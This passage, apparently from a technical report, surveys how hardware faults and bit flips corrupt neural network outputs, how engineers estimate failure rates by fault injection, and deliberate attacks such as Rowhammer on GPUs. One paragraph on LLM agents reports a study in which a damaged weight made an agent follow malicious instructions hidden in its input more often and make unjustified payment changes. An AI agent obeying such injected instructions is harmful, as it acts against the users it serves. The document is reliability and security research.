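Many image networks also use max pooling, which takes a small block of neighbouring activations and keeps only the largest. Pooling discards a wrong value that is smaller than its neighbours but keeps a wrong value of 5,000, because it is almost certainly the largest in the block. ReLU and pooling therefore both discard errors that make an activation too small and let through those that make it far too large, which is the kind of error that a flip in the top exponent bit tends to cause.

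Normalisation can reduce large errors by rescaling each activation according to the size of the others around it, which pulls an extreme value back towards the normal range. This may distort the neighbouring activations, because one enormous value in the calculation makes them all smaller.

An error that survives all these steps may still not change the final choice. A classifier gives each label a score and reports the label with the highest one. Suppose the scores are 0.7 for "truck" and 0.2 for "bus". An error can lower the first by 0.2 and raise the second by 0.2, and the answer is still "truck". With scores of 0.41 and 0.39, a much smaller error changes the answer. A flipped bit that is harmless for a clear picture can therefore cause a wrong answer for a difficult one.

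### How often one fault reaches the output

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) made one of the first careful measurements of how a single flipped bit affects a network's output, in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They simulated an accelerator 3,000 times for each hardware component, flipping one random bit per run. They tested four image classifiers (ConvNet, AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN) and six number formats, three floating-point and three fixed-point. A fixed-point format resembles INT8 but reserves a set number of bits for the part before the binary point. These networks are now long out of date, so the results matter mainly for the mechanisms they revealed.

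ReLU and pooling erased an average of 84% of the errors in AlexNet with FP16 before they reached the last layer. About 5.5% of the remaining errors changed the ranking of the labels, which is fewer than one in a hundred of all the errors.

The size of the wrong value predicted its effect well. Among the errors that changed AlexNet's answer, 80% pushed an activation outside its layer's normal range, compared with fewer than 10% of the harmless errors. This is why some protection schemes check activations against these ranges or cap them.

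The chance that an error changed the answer also depended on the layer where it occurred. AlexNet and CaffeNet normalise their activations after each of the first two layers, and errors from those layers rarely changed the answer. Errors in the fully connected layers at the end did so more often, since every activation there influences every score and few steps remain to dampen the error. ConvNet was the most vulnerable of the four networks. It has only five layers and no normalisation, and with only ten labels, a small disturbance can easily change their ranking.

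The number format mattered more than the choice of network. Two of the fixed-point formats have 32 bits, but the first puts 21 of them before the binary point and 10 after it, while the second puts 5 before and 26 after. The highest bit below the sign bit is worth about a million in the first format and 16 in the second. In AlexNet, a single fault changed the answer in 7.19% of runs with the first format, and the rate with the second was 240 times lower. The network did not need values in the hundreds of thousands, so the first format's extra range only allowed larger errors.

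In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues put this difference at 260-fold and mistakenly call the two formats floating-point. The bit counts they give match the two 32-bit fixed-point formats in their list of data types, and the 2017 paper also describes both formats as fixed-point.

The retrospective sets the original results beside those of later studies. Each figure in this selection is the probability that a single fault reaches the output:

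| Network | Task | Number format | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | Photographs | FP32 | 0.0162 |
| VGG16 | Photographs | 32-bit fixed-point | 0.0104 |
| AlexNet | Photographs | INT8 | 0.008 |
| AlexNet | Photographs | FP32 | 0.0038 |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | INT8 | 0.0025 |
| VGG11 | Traffic signs | 32-bit fixed-point | 0.001 |
| Two driving networks | Driving | 32-bit fixed-point | 0.0012 and 0.00092 |

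The figures, averaged over all the places where a fault can occur, range from about 0.001 to 0.016, or from one fault in about 1,100 to one in 62. A flip in a top exponent bit is far more dangerous than even the highest of these averages indicates.

Comparing the rows can be misleading. AlexNet appears twice as vulnerable with INT8 as with FP32, although the arithmetic above suggests the opposite. This is probably because the FP32 study flipped bits in the simulated hardware's flip-flops and memories, while the INT8 study flipped them directly in a layer's output, after the point where some faults would have been masked. Nearly all these studies also assume that a fault flips exactly one bit, but Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips were a minority of the corruptions in their simulated GPU.

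How far an error spreads depends on how often the chip reuses the damaged number. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a flip-flop that holds a weight for four multiplications and then receives a new one. An error in the flip-flop damages only four outputs, far fewer than an error in the weight's copy in main memory would.

### Scenes with many objects

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. One error can make it miss objects, report objects that aren't there or put boxes in the wrong place. In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), single bit flips in memory made detectors report well over 100 non-existent objects in an image in the worst cases, or miss about 90% of the objects they had correctly found without the fault.

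Object detectors can mask some errors after the network has run, when ordinary software discards boxes with low scores and merges boxes that overlap. *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit* reports that this step removed many of the false detections that radiation caused in YOLOv7-tiny, a small detector running on an embedded vision chip in a proton beam. The step can only remove boxes, so it cannot recover a pedestrian the network missed.

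Both kinds of failure also occur when hardware is exposed to a neutron beam. *Assessment of radiation induced soft error* (2024) reports 77 silent failures of a detector for uncrewed boats, including missed objects and detections of objects that did not exist. The rate of silent corruption calculated from the beam data is 34.3 FIT at sea level and 308.6 FIT, nine times as high, on Lake Titicaca, high in the Andes.

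The hardware on a small board may give no sign that anything is wrong. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier on such a board in a proton beam. The classifier stopped seven times, and someone had to restart the software, reboot the board or cycle its power. Twice, the board returned a wrong label and kept running normally.

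Papers in this field use the word "fault" to mean different things. In *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection*, Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg (2026) tested three recent YOLO detectors on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a popular embedded board, and report that all three were robust to the faults. These faults were about 350,000 synthetic camera images with blur, fog, darkness or lens distortion. The study flipped no bits, so it tested bad input on working hardware and gives no evidence about soft errors.

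Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues flipped bits in the parameters of their driving-scene network. They defined the error rate as the share of pixels that changed class. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect, but flipping the top exponent bit changed the class of 35% of the pixels on average.

Some individual parameters had a very large effect on the output, including the last layer's biases, one for each of the six classes. If an error made a negative bias more negative, the network never chose that class again. If it made a positive bias larger, the network chose that class for every pixel. In a car, the first error could prevent the network from labelling any pixel as a particular kind of object.

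Changing the activation function reduced the damage. The mean error rate over the tested flips was 4.21% with ReLU, compared with 2.55% and 2.30% with two functions that limit every activation to between 0 and 1. These two functions also somewhat reduced normal accuracy.

Compressing the ReLU version by removing its less important parts raised its mean error rate from 4.21% to 6.16%, because fewer spare parts remained to absorb an error, although particles are also less likely to hit a smaller network. Converting the weights to 8 bits then lowered the mean to 0.76%. The biases, which kept 32 bits, became the only sensitive parameters, but the flips that still caused errors changed 28% of the pixels on average.

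### Vision transformers

Many newer image networks are vision transformers. They cut the picture into patches and use a calculation called attention, in which every patch can draw on information from every other patch. Attention can therefore spread the effect of a wrong activation across the whole picture in one step, whereas a convolutional layer spreads it only to the activation's neighbourhood.

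Testing such large models by detailed simulation alone could take years. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* therefore combines more than 70 hours in a neutron beam with more than 600 hours of simulation, for 12 models on two generations of Nvidia GPUs. A group led by Paolo Rech ran vision transformers on Google's small Coral TPUs at the ChipIr neutron source. Larger and more complex models were more likely to produce a wrong output, according to ISIS's *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*.

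Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, with a total dose equivalent to 104 million years at ground level. The faults typically corrupted a rectangular block of a layer's output instead of one number. The team then built software that reproduces this pattern and used it to inject 6 million faults. Fully connected and convolutional layers were more vulnerable than others. The same kinds of fault spread through the network differently depending on the input picture, especially in models with attention, so a test with only a few pictures can easily miss dangerous combinations of fault and picture.

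### Language models

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. A wrong token can therefore affect the rest of the answer, whereas an image classifier's mistake affects only the result for that image.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They ran the models on a real Nvidia A100 GPU and flipped bits in its registers, the small stores that hold each instruction's inputs. Registers also hold memory addresses, so this method covers errors that flipping bits only in weights and activations would miss.

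On average, 21.7% of runs with one bit flip ended abnormally, either producing different text or halting. With eight flips, 85.6% did. Halts accounted for a growing share of these, mostly because a damaged address pointed to memory the program isn't allowed to use. Silent corruption rose much more slowly because a program that halts can't also deliver wrong text.

As in the 0.5 example, the effect of a silent error depended on which bit flipped. Flips in the low bits changed the text in fewer than 1% of runs, while flips in bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, changed it in about 24% of runs in the worst GPT-2 and Llama models. Flips of the sign bit did far less harm. In one case that Chai and colleagues traced, a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the huge number spread through the following calculations. Of the silent corruptions they analysed, 89% came from wrong numbers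 like this one and 11% from wrong addresses that were still valid.

The output layer, which scores every possible next token, was the most sensitive part. In the smaller Qwen3 model, more than 18% of the errors that reached this layer's output changed the text. For the normalisation layers, the share was generally below 2%.

Chai and colleagues injected a fixed number of faults into each run and found that, within each model family, the larger model was less likely to fail after a given flip. The beam tests of vision transformers seem to contradict this because they did not fix the number of faults. In a beam, a larger model collects more faults because it occupies the chip for longer and keeps more data there, and this can outweigh its lower chance of failing after each one.

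The timing of a fault also matters. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which covers three language models and 13 tasks, found that the processing stage at which a fault struck had a dominant influence on the result. Calculation errors were particularly harmful while the model was producing its first token. Errors while it was reading the prompt distorted the intermediate results it keeps for the rest of the answer.

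Researchers disagree about which tasks faults affect most. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, found more damage in tasks that need complex reasoning. Chai and colleagues found the opposite. After eight faults, some of their models still solved a school mathematics problem in about 60% of runs, while GPT-2's success on a passage of ordinary text fell from 68.6% to below 10%. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because a mathematics problem counts as solved if the final number is right, even if the fault has changed the working. Chai and colleagues also used single problems that each model reliably solved without faults, so their result gives little evidence about problems that a model can only just solve.

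### What counts as a wrong output

Although a fault-free run gives a clear reference for a classifier's output, Li and colleagues used four definitions of silent data corruption in 2017: a change in the top label, a new top label from outside the original top five, and a shift of more than 10% or more than 20% in the top label's confidence. For networks with 1,000 labels, the choice of definition made little difference, because an error that changed the top label usually met the other definitions too. For ConvNet, which has ten labels, the results differed widely between definitions. A new top label was nearly always among the original top five, and the confidence often shifted without a change in the top label.

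A language model has no such short list of answers. Chai and colleagues count any changed token as corruption, which is easy to check but treats writing "big" for "large" the same as writing "grams" for "milligrams". Whether most faults count as harmful can depend on the definition used. Napolean and colleagues asked their medical model questions that it normally answered correctly and flipped a high bit in one running sum. The text changed in 85% of cases, but the answer changed in only 5.8% of trials.

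A model's output can also differ from a reference text when the hardware has no fault. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a model's answers can change with the number of simultaneous requests, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU. These changes affect rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. Everything after that token may then differ. An experimenter therefore has to keep the whole set-up fixed, and an operator can't treat a changed sentence as proof of a fault.

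Scores on a set of test questions avoid this problem but hide others. According to a published abstract of *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2025), accuracy can suggest a resilience that disappears when the text is examined more closely. *Not All Errors Are Equal* adds that the model must be good at the task to begin with, because a fault can hardly lower the score of a model that mostly guesses.

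*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) sorts the damage by type. The model may produce garbled tokens, switch to another language, reason incorrectly or stop too early. Relatively low error rates were more likely to disturb the reasoning. Users may believe a fluent argument that contains a false step, because it is harder to notice than garbled text.

When a model acts as an agent that operates other software, researchers can check whether it completed its task. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 4,300 faulty runs with more than 2,400 clean ones, using three models of 27 to 30 billion parameters. In each faulty run, the researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, since common error correction would repair a single flip, and left the damaged weight in place for the whole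 run.

When an agent sent a malformed command to a tool, it sometimes noticed that nothing had happened, or compared the command with the tool's description, and tried again. Agents still completed the task in 3 to 26% of such cases, depending on the model. Agents that began repeating a single token never recovered and continued until they reached their limit. On a set of smart-home tasks, the share of exactly correct results fell only from 75.6 to 71.4%, but the average output length rose by half, almost entirely because of these repetitions.

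Other agents stayed fluent and issued valid commands with wrong contents, such as a misread number or an unjustified change to a payment. Grammar and format checks would not catch these errors. One damaged weight also made an agent more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. The success rate of these attacks rose from 31% to 43%, while the agent did its normal work as well as before. Rubey and colleagues picked this fault because it had already caused such a failure, and the success rate barely changed across all random faults.

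### When one bad frame matters to a vehicle

A driving planner outputs a path or a steering angle, and many slightly different paths are equally safe. A change of a tenth of a degree is harmless on an empty road but may matter beside a parked lorry, so any fixed threshold for a "wrong" angle is somewhat arbitrary. *Thales* avoids a yes-or-no verdict for classifiers by measuring a network's average accuracy after a fault. For vehicles, a more direct test is to let the simulated car drive on and see whether it leaves its lane or hits something.

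Processing many frames a second also limits the effect of a soft error on the vehicle. If an error in an activation spoils one frame, the next is normally correct, and at thirty frames a second a car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 1.2 metres between frames. Tracking software commonly waits until an object has appeared in several frames before the car reacts to it, and keeps a known object in its list when one frame fails to show it. If the rule is three frames out of five, the car won't brake for a pedestrian falsely detected in a single frame or accelerate because a single frame missed a real one.

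One bad frame can still matter in a few situations. The car may have an emergency function that reacts to a single frame because waiting would take too long. An object may appear so late that losing even one frame leaves too little time to react. The wrong value may also enter a part of the system that carries values over from frame to frame. If software smooths an object's position by averaging each new value with the previous average, a single NaN makes every later average NaN until something resets it.

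A flipped bit in a stored weight is much more dangerous, because it affects every frame. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) evaluates such faults by their effect on how a driver-assistance system controls the car. The observed hazards included unwanted acceleration, lane departures and collisions. The experimenters deliberately chose harmful flips, so the results show how much harm a corrupted weight can cause, but not how often a random flip would cause it.

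The tracking rule gives no protection in this case, because a network with a damaged weight may make the same mistake in all five frames. The software will then treat the repeated result as confirmed.

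## How engineers estimate failure rates by injecting test faults

Beam tests need a finished chip and time at one of a few facilities, so engineers get many of their reliability figures from fault injection. They put faults into a running program or a simulated chip and record what happens. Attackers also use fault injection, but in this section the term refers only to testing.

The engineer picks a place and a moment, usually at random, and flips a bit there. The program then runs to the end, and the engineer compares its output with that of a fault-free run. If 10 of 1,000 such runs end in silent corruption, the estimated probability that a fault causes silent corruption is 1%. This probability is conditional on a fault occurring, so the engineer also needs to know how often faults occur to get a failure rate.

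### Four levels of detail

The quickest tests run in the software framework that runs the network, such as PyTorch. The tester changes a bit in a weight or an activation and lets the network continue. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (2023), Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues made single weight bits stick at 0 or 1 in ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Such tests work before the chip exists, but they miss faults in anything the framework doesn't represent, above all the control logic. The tool in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) covers only the data path, assuming that the hardware protects the control logic, and leaves out cases where one particle flips several bits at once. Software tests only approximate faults in the data path too, because a weight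 flipped in software affects every multiplication that uses it, while on a chip a particle may hit a temporary copy that only a few multiplications use.

A more detailed test changes the result of one machine instruction while the program runs on a real GPU. Like the register flips of Chai and colleagues, this can corrupt memory addresses as well as numbers. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) describes a campaign of this kind that injected permanent faults into registers and arithmetic units and took about 96 hours on one desktop GPU. Testers can still inject faults only where a program has access, so they cannot reach memory buffers and can only imitate the effects of a fault in the scheduler, which assigns work to the processor blocks.

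Designers write a chip at register-transfer level (RTL), which lists every register and what it receives at each clock tick. A tester can therefore flip any of these bits at any tick and follow the error. Jonckers and colleagues used RTL to find the sensitive registers in their array. In a small three-layer network, flips in the 32-bit accumulators, which collect the running sums, changed the answer in up to about 25% of cases, while flips in the 8-bit weight and activation registers rarely did.

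RTL also includes the control signals. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a control bit that makes a cell in the array take over the running sum of the cell above. If a fault switches this bit on during a calculation, the bit travels down the column and corrupts the sums of all the cells below, so a fault near the top does the most harm. RTL specifies what the logic computes but not which gates compute it, so an RTL simulation can't reproduce a voltage pulse that starts in a particular gate.

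To inject faults into individual gates, the tester needs a gate-level model, which contains every gate and connection. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes such tests on an accelerator for satellites. Each test injected 100,000 faults, each of which flipped either a stored bit or the output of one gate for one clock cycle. In the unprotected design, 6.5 to 7.6% of the faults produced an incorrect result. The simulations were so slow that the tests used smaller network layers than the paper's other experiments. A gate-level model also doesn't simulate the particle that would cause the fault. The tester usually picks the gate at random, but a real particle is more likely to hit a large transistor than a small one.

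The published run times differ enormously, though they cover different amounts of work:

| Level | Work done | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Software framework | One fault in ResNet-20, tried on 10,000 small images (Ruospo and colleagues) | 0.19 seconds |
| GPU instructions | One fault in a complete program, averaged over 115,000 runs (*Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*) | 8 seconds |
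| RTL, whole chip | One pass through the first layer of ResNet-50 (Tonetto and colleagues) | 76 minutes |
| Gate level | A whole campaign with 63 short programs (Tung and colleagues) | over 3 million hours |

Engineers can check these simulations by exposing a real chip to a particle beam, which reaches every part of the chip while it runs at full speed. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* draws on beam data equivalent to more than 13 million years of natural exposure. But experimenters see only how each run ended and usually can't tell which part of the chip the particle hit, so a beam test alone does little to help a designer decide what to protect.

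### Simulating only the part with the fault

One way to get hardware detail without simulating a whole chip is to copy the design into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) describes such a copy of NVDLA, an open accelerator design, with fault injection built in. The copy ran ResNet-18 on a small image in 4.59 milliseconds. However, the largest chips have too many transistors to fit on an FPGA.

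Engineers can also calculate a matrix product normally and then alter the result as a fault in the target chip would have. They must first work out which results each fault would affect. *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (2022) reports that this method simulated hundreds of thousands of faults within hours on an ordinary processor, whereas older methods would have needed days to simulate one.

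ENFOR-SA simulates the array only for the block of numbers that the fault affects, and PyTorch runs the rest of the network. When PyTorch reaches the chosen layer, the tool passes one small block of activations and one of weights to an RTL simulation of the array, flips a bit at the chosen clock cycle, and puts the result back into the layer's output. For the first layer of ResNet-50 on an 8-by-8 array, this cut the time from 76 minutes to under 6 seconds. Over five array sizes, ENFOR-SA was on average 569 times as fast as simulating the whole chip. Complete test campaigns took 6% longer than flipping bits purely in software.

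Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers. An average of 2.98% of the faults changed the top label in the software-only tests, compared with 0.55% in the tests that simulated the chip's array. Many faults in the array never reach the software, for instance because the chip multiplies the damaged weight by an activation of zero.

Software injection overstated the danger by a factor of 1.6 for GoogLeNet and 11 for the vision transformer DeiT-Tiny. Because the gap varies so much between networks, dividing old software results by five would not reliably correct them. ENFOR-SA simulates only the array, so it misses faults in the on-chip memory and the controller that feeds the array.

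### How many faults to inject

ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each. Every bit can stick at 0 or at 1, which gives 17,174,144 possible faults. Ruospo and colleagues tried them all, and it took 37 days. For larger networks that is out of the question, so testers inject a random sample and calculate its size with a formula that Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, brought into wide use:

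n = N ÷ (1 + e² × (N − 1) ÷ (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Here n is the number of faults to inject, N is the number of possible faults, and e is the margin of error. The value of t depends on the desired confidence level (2.58 for 99%), and p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. Testers who can't estimate p use 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

For ResNet-20, with a margin of 1% and 99% confidence:

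t² × p × (1 − p) = 2.58² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.6641

e² × (N − 1) = 0.0001 × 17,174,143 = 1,717.4

n = 17,174,144 ÷ (1 + 1,717.4 ÷ 1.6641) = 16,625

Engineers can estimate the failure rate by testing fewer than one in a thousand of the possible faults. The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the network. MobileNetV2 has eight times as many possible faults and needs a sample of 16,639, and even an infinitely large network would need only 16,641.

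A margin of 1% means one percentage point in either direction, which is too coarse if failures are rare. The average of 0.55% in the ENFOR-SA tests, for example, is smaller than the margin. To narrow the margin to 0.1 points for ResNet-20, a tester would need to inject about 1.5 million faults, or about 66,000 if earlier tests justified setting p to 0.01.

The sample also provides little information about individual parts of the network. ResNet-20's first layer is so small that it would receive only 27 of the 16,625 faults, which leaves a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points for that layer. Ruospo and colleagues therefore applied the formula separately to each bit position in each layer. With p at 0.5 throughout, this required 4.9 million faults. They then set p lower for bits whose flips barely change a weight, which reduced the number to 207,837, or 1.2% of all possible faults.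 Because they had already tried every fault, they could confirm that the estimates were accurate.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduced the number further by considering the value that a flip corrupts. Flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.5 enormous, for example, but turns 4 into almost zero. TreeFI divides each layer's values into ranges in which a given flip has a similar effect, and injects most faults into ranges that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict. It then combines the results according to how often each range occurs:

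failure rate = W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂ + …

where W is the share of values in a range and p is the failure rate measured there. Suppose 90% of the values lie in a range where 0.1% of flips change the answer, and 10% in a range where 5% do. The failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

For faults in activations, TreeFI needed on average 45 times fewer injections than the method of Ruospo and colleagues, and up to 72 times fewer. For weights, which vary less, it needed on average 11 times fewer. On ResNet-8, testing the activations took 28 minutes instead of more than seven hours, and the estimates stayed within one point of the results of an exhaustive campaign. On the first layer of DeiT-Tiny, the time fell from 41 hours to 20 minutes. All these tests flipped single bits in 32-bit numbers. Bires and colleagues state that they wanted to sample such faults more efficiently, not to judge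 how realistic the faults are.

### From a probability to FIT

To turn the conditional probability into a failure rate, engineers multiply it by the raw fault rate:

FIT = raw fault rate × probability that a fault causes a failure

Engineers estimate the failure rate for each part of the chip and add up the results. The raw fault rate usually comes from beam tests of simple circuits.

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, estimate 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per flip-flop per day in geostationary orbit. Their 8-by-8 accelerator has 4,648 flip-flops, so its raw rate is

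2.82 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,648 ÷ 24 × 1,000,000,000 = about 54,600 FIT

or one upset every two years. In the ENFOR-SA tests, 0.34% of the faults in an 8-by-8 array changed ResNet-50's top label. If that figure also held for this accelerator and the array were always busy, wrong labels would occur at

54,600 × 0.0034 = about 186 FIT

With the software-only figure of 0.97%, the result would be about 530 FIT. The two arrays differ in design, so the comparison only illustrates the method, but the choice of injection level can change the final rate almost threefold.

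The calculation must also allow for how much a program uses each part of the chip. A fault in a floating-point unit can't harm a program that uses only whole numbers. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, a study led by Nvidia, deals with this on a GPU in three steps:

1. In a neutron beam, small programs repeat one type of instruction over and over. This gives the rate at which particles corrupt the results of that instruction, and the patterns of wrong bits.
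2. The testers inject the same patterns into complete programs and measure how often each one causes silent corruption.
3. They combine the two, weighted by how often each program uses each type of instruction.

As a formula, with a sum over all instruction types n and error patterns m:

FIT = s × Σ (fₙ × rₙₘ × pₙₘ)

where f is the share of instructions of that type, r the rate of the error pattern from the beam and p the probability from injection. The factor s reflects how many instructions the program issues per clock cycle, since a busy GPU has more calculations for a particle to spoil.

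Leaving out either half gave misleading results. When the team counted every corrupted instruction as a failure, the estimates for six programs were more than ten times too high. Using only injection, with simple bit flips, changed two of the five programs ranked most vulnerable.

### One fault, many wrong bits

Most injection tests put one fault into each run, which is reasonable for radiation. At the upset rate above and a clock speed of 100 MHz, the chance of a particle upsetting the 8-by-8 accelerator during a million clock cycles is about 1.5 in ten billion, and the chance of two upsets is about one in 10²⁰. Many tests also assume that each fault corrupts only one bit, which is much more doubtful.

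The most detailed evidence comes from a gate-level study that Tung and colleagues published in May 2026. They ran 63 short programs, such as additions and matrix products, on a model containing two processor blocks from a data-centre GPU, and forced one point in the circuit at a time to stay at 0 or 1. The simulations took more than three million hours of computing time. About 25,000 of the simulations ended in silent corruption.

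These runs produced about 600 million wrong values. Just over half were zeros, 48% were ordinary numbers with flipped bits, and 1% were infinities or NaN. Single-bit flips never made up more than 40% of the ordinary numbers, so at most about one wrong value in five fit the usual assumption that a fault flips a single bit. Wrong values also appeared at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address, probably because neighbouring GPU threads share circuits.

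A test that flips one random bit can therefore overestimate or underestimate the failure rate. In a 32-bit floating-point number, it picks one of the eight exponent bits a quarter of the time, but these bits flipped least often in the gate-level study, so the test may produce too many enormous values. On the other hand, it changes only one number, while a real fault may change thousands. The single-bit tests by Li and colleagues and others still show which bits and layers are sensitive, but their averages are unreliable as failure probabilities for a GPU.

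The gate-level figures also have limits. They describe permanent defects, and soft errors may produce a different mix. The large share of zeros may also be partly due to the test programs, whose output memory started out filled with zeros. If a fault stopped a calculation, the zero remained. In a real program that reuses its memory, an old result might remain instead, which could disrupt a network more.

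### Comparing simulation with the beam

Beam tests show that a soft error can spread as well. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* compares beam tests with fault injection on the same model of GPU, Nvidia's V100. A neutron that corrupted a matrix multiplication usually left more than one wrong number in the result, whereas injecting a single bit flip into an instruction always left exactly one.

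The team therefore tried three other kinds of fault: a random value in one register, random values across a whole warp, and zeros across a whole warp. A warp is a group of 32 threads that a GPU runs together, and a fault in the shared control logic can affect the whole group. The team injected 2,000 faults of each kind, plus 2,000 single bit flips, into each version of the object detector YOLOv3. With all four kinds combined, the share of critical errors, meaning those that changed the detections, was close to the share in the beam. With single bit flips alone, critical errors were 3.5 times rarer for 16-bit numbers and 8.7 times rarer for 32-bit numbers.

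This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the injection tests used only camera frames that had already led to critical errors in the beam tests. The Nvidia-led study provides a more independent check. Its calculated failure rates for four scientific programs on an older GPU, the K40, fell within the confidence intervals of direct beam tests, but those intervals were wide and none of the programs was a neural network.

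The YOLOv3 result seems to contradict ENFOR-SA, where software-only tests overstated the danger fivefold. The results probably differ because the two studies examined different stages. Many hardware faults disappear before they reach the software, so tests that start in the software inject too many errors. The errors that do get through are often larger and more widespread than one flipped bit, so tests that flip single bits make each error too mild. These two mistakes partly cancel out, to a degree that depends on the chip and the network.

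Tung and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the speed of software injection. Testers would choose errors according to measured frequencies, so that zeros, special values and multi-bit flips appear in realistic proportions for each part of the chip, and would space them in memory in the pattern that hardware faults produce. The frequencies Tung and colleagues measured come from permanent defects, so testers would have to repeat the measurements with transient faults before using the method for soft errors.

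## Faults caused on purpose: what has been shown publicly

Failure rates from beam tests and simulations are based on the assumption that faults occur at random. An attacker who injects faults can choose when and, to some extent, where they occur, and can try again after a failed attempt. A flipped bit in a weight has the same effect whatever the cause, but the statistics used to manage random faults don't apply to deliberate ones.

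### Why a failure rate does not measure the risk of attack

The failure rate for random faults depends on uncontrolled particle strikes and is an average over all the places they might hit, most of which are harmless. In an attack, the number of faults depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, and the average means little if the attacker can target one place. In the 8-bit driving-scene network of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, bit flips changed under 1% of the pixels on average, but the few harmful ones changed more than a quarter. The average is the relevant figure for radiation, but the larger figure would apply to an attacker who could reach one of the sensitive bits.

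Google's proton test gives an idea of how far apart the two rates can be. It found a cross-section of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ cm² for uncorrectable errors in a TPU's HBM, which corresponds at sea level to

3 × 10⁻⁹ × 13 × 1,000,000,000 = 39 FIT

or one such error in about 2,900 years. In an attack published in August 2026, researchers caused 11 uncorrectable errors in a single day on a graphics card with ECC, a rate more than ten million times as high. The two devices have different kinds of memory, so the ratio is very rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

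Protection against random faults also relies on two faults rarely coinciding. SECDED is enough as long as flips are rare and scattered, but an attack that produces thousands of flips in one region of memory will eventually put two or three in the same word.

Repeated attempts leave traces, however. Several uncorrectable errors on one card within a few weeks point to either a defective chip or an attack. The operator can't tell which from the count alone, but the card should come out of service in both cases.

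### What access an attacker needs

Someone with physical access to a device can make its chip miscalculate, for instance by disturbing the power supply. The effect resembles accidental voltage droop, except that the attacker chooses when it happens. Such an attack reaches one device at a time. Makers of payment cards have designed against it for decades because strangers always have possession of their products. A car is similarly exposed, since an owner, a garage or a thief may have it for hours, while few people ever get near the hardware in a locked data centre.

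Rowhammer attacks need no physical contact with the hardware. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, and its rows of cells are so close together that heavy access to some rows can drain charge from cells in nearby rows. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to write. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the victim but does not need administrator rights.

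A privileged component, such as the operating system, a driver or the boot firmware, can overwrite the loaded weights. This requires far more access than Rowhammer, and an attacker who has it could also steal the model or switch the machine off. ECC would not detect the change, because no memory cell fails and each new value is stored with valid check bits. A second processor in lockstep would not detect it either if it read the same altered weights.

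### GPUHammer and the advice to turn on ECC

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, showed that Rowhammer, by then known for more than a decade as a problem in the main memory of ordinary computers, also works on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a popular workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Its GDDR6 memory is DRAM made for graphics cards. With ECC switched off, a single flipped bit in a weight could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

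An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than random guessing among 1,000 labels. A hospital or bank would probably notice such a collapse within minutes, so the result is better evidence for sabotage than for hidden manipulation.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on ECC, noting that the researchers had found it effective. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that the advice covered workstation and data-centre cards and Jetson, NVIDIA's line of small embedded computers, and that nobody was exploiting the weakness at the time. ECC slowed machine-learning tasks by up to 10%, which may explain why some operators leave it off. The Toronto team warned that future attacks with more bit flips might overwhelm ECC.

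### From a damaged model to the whole machine

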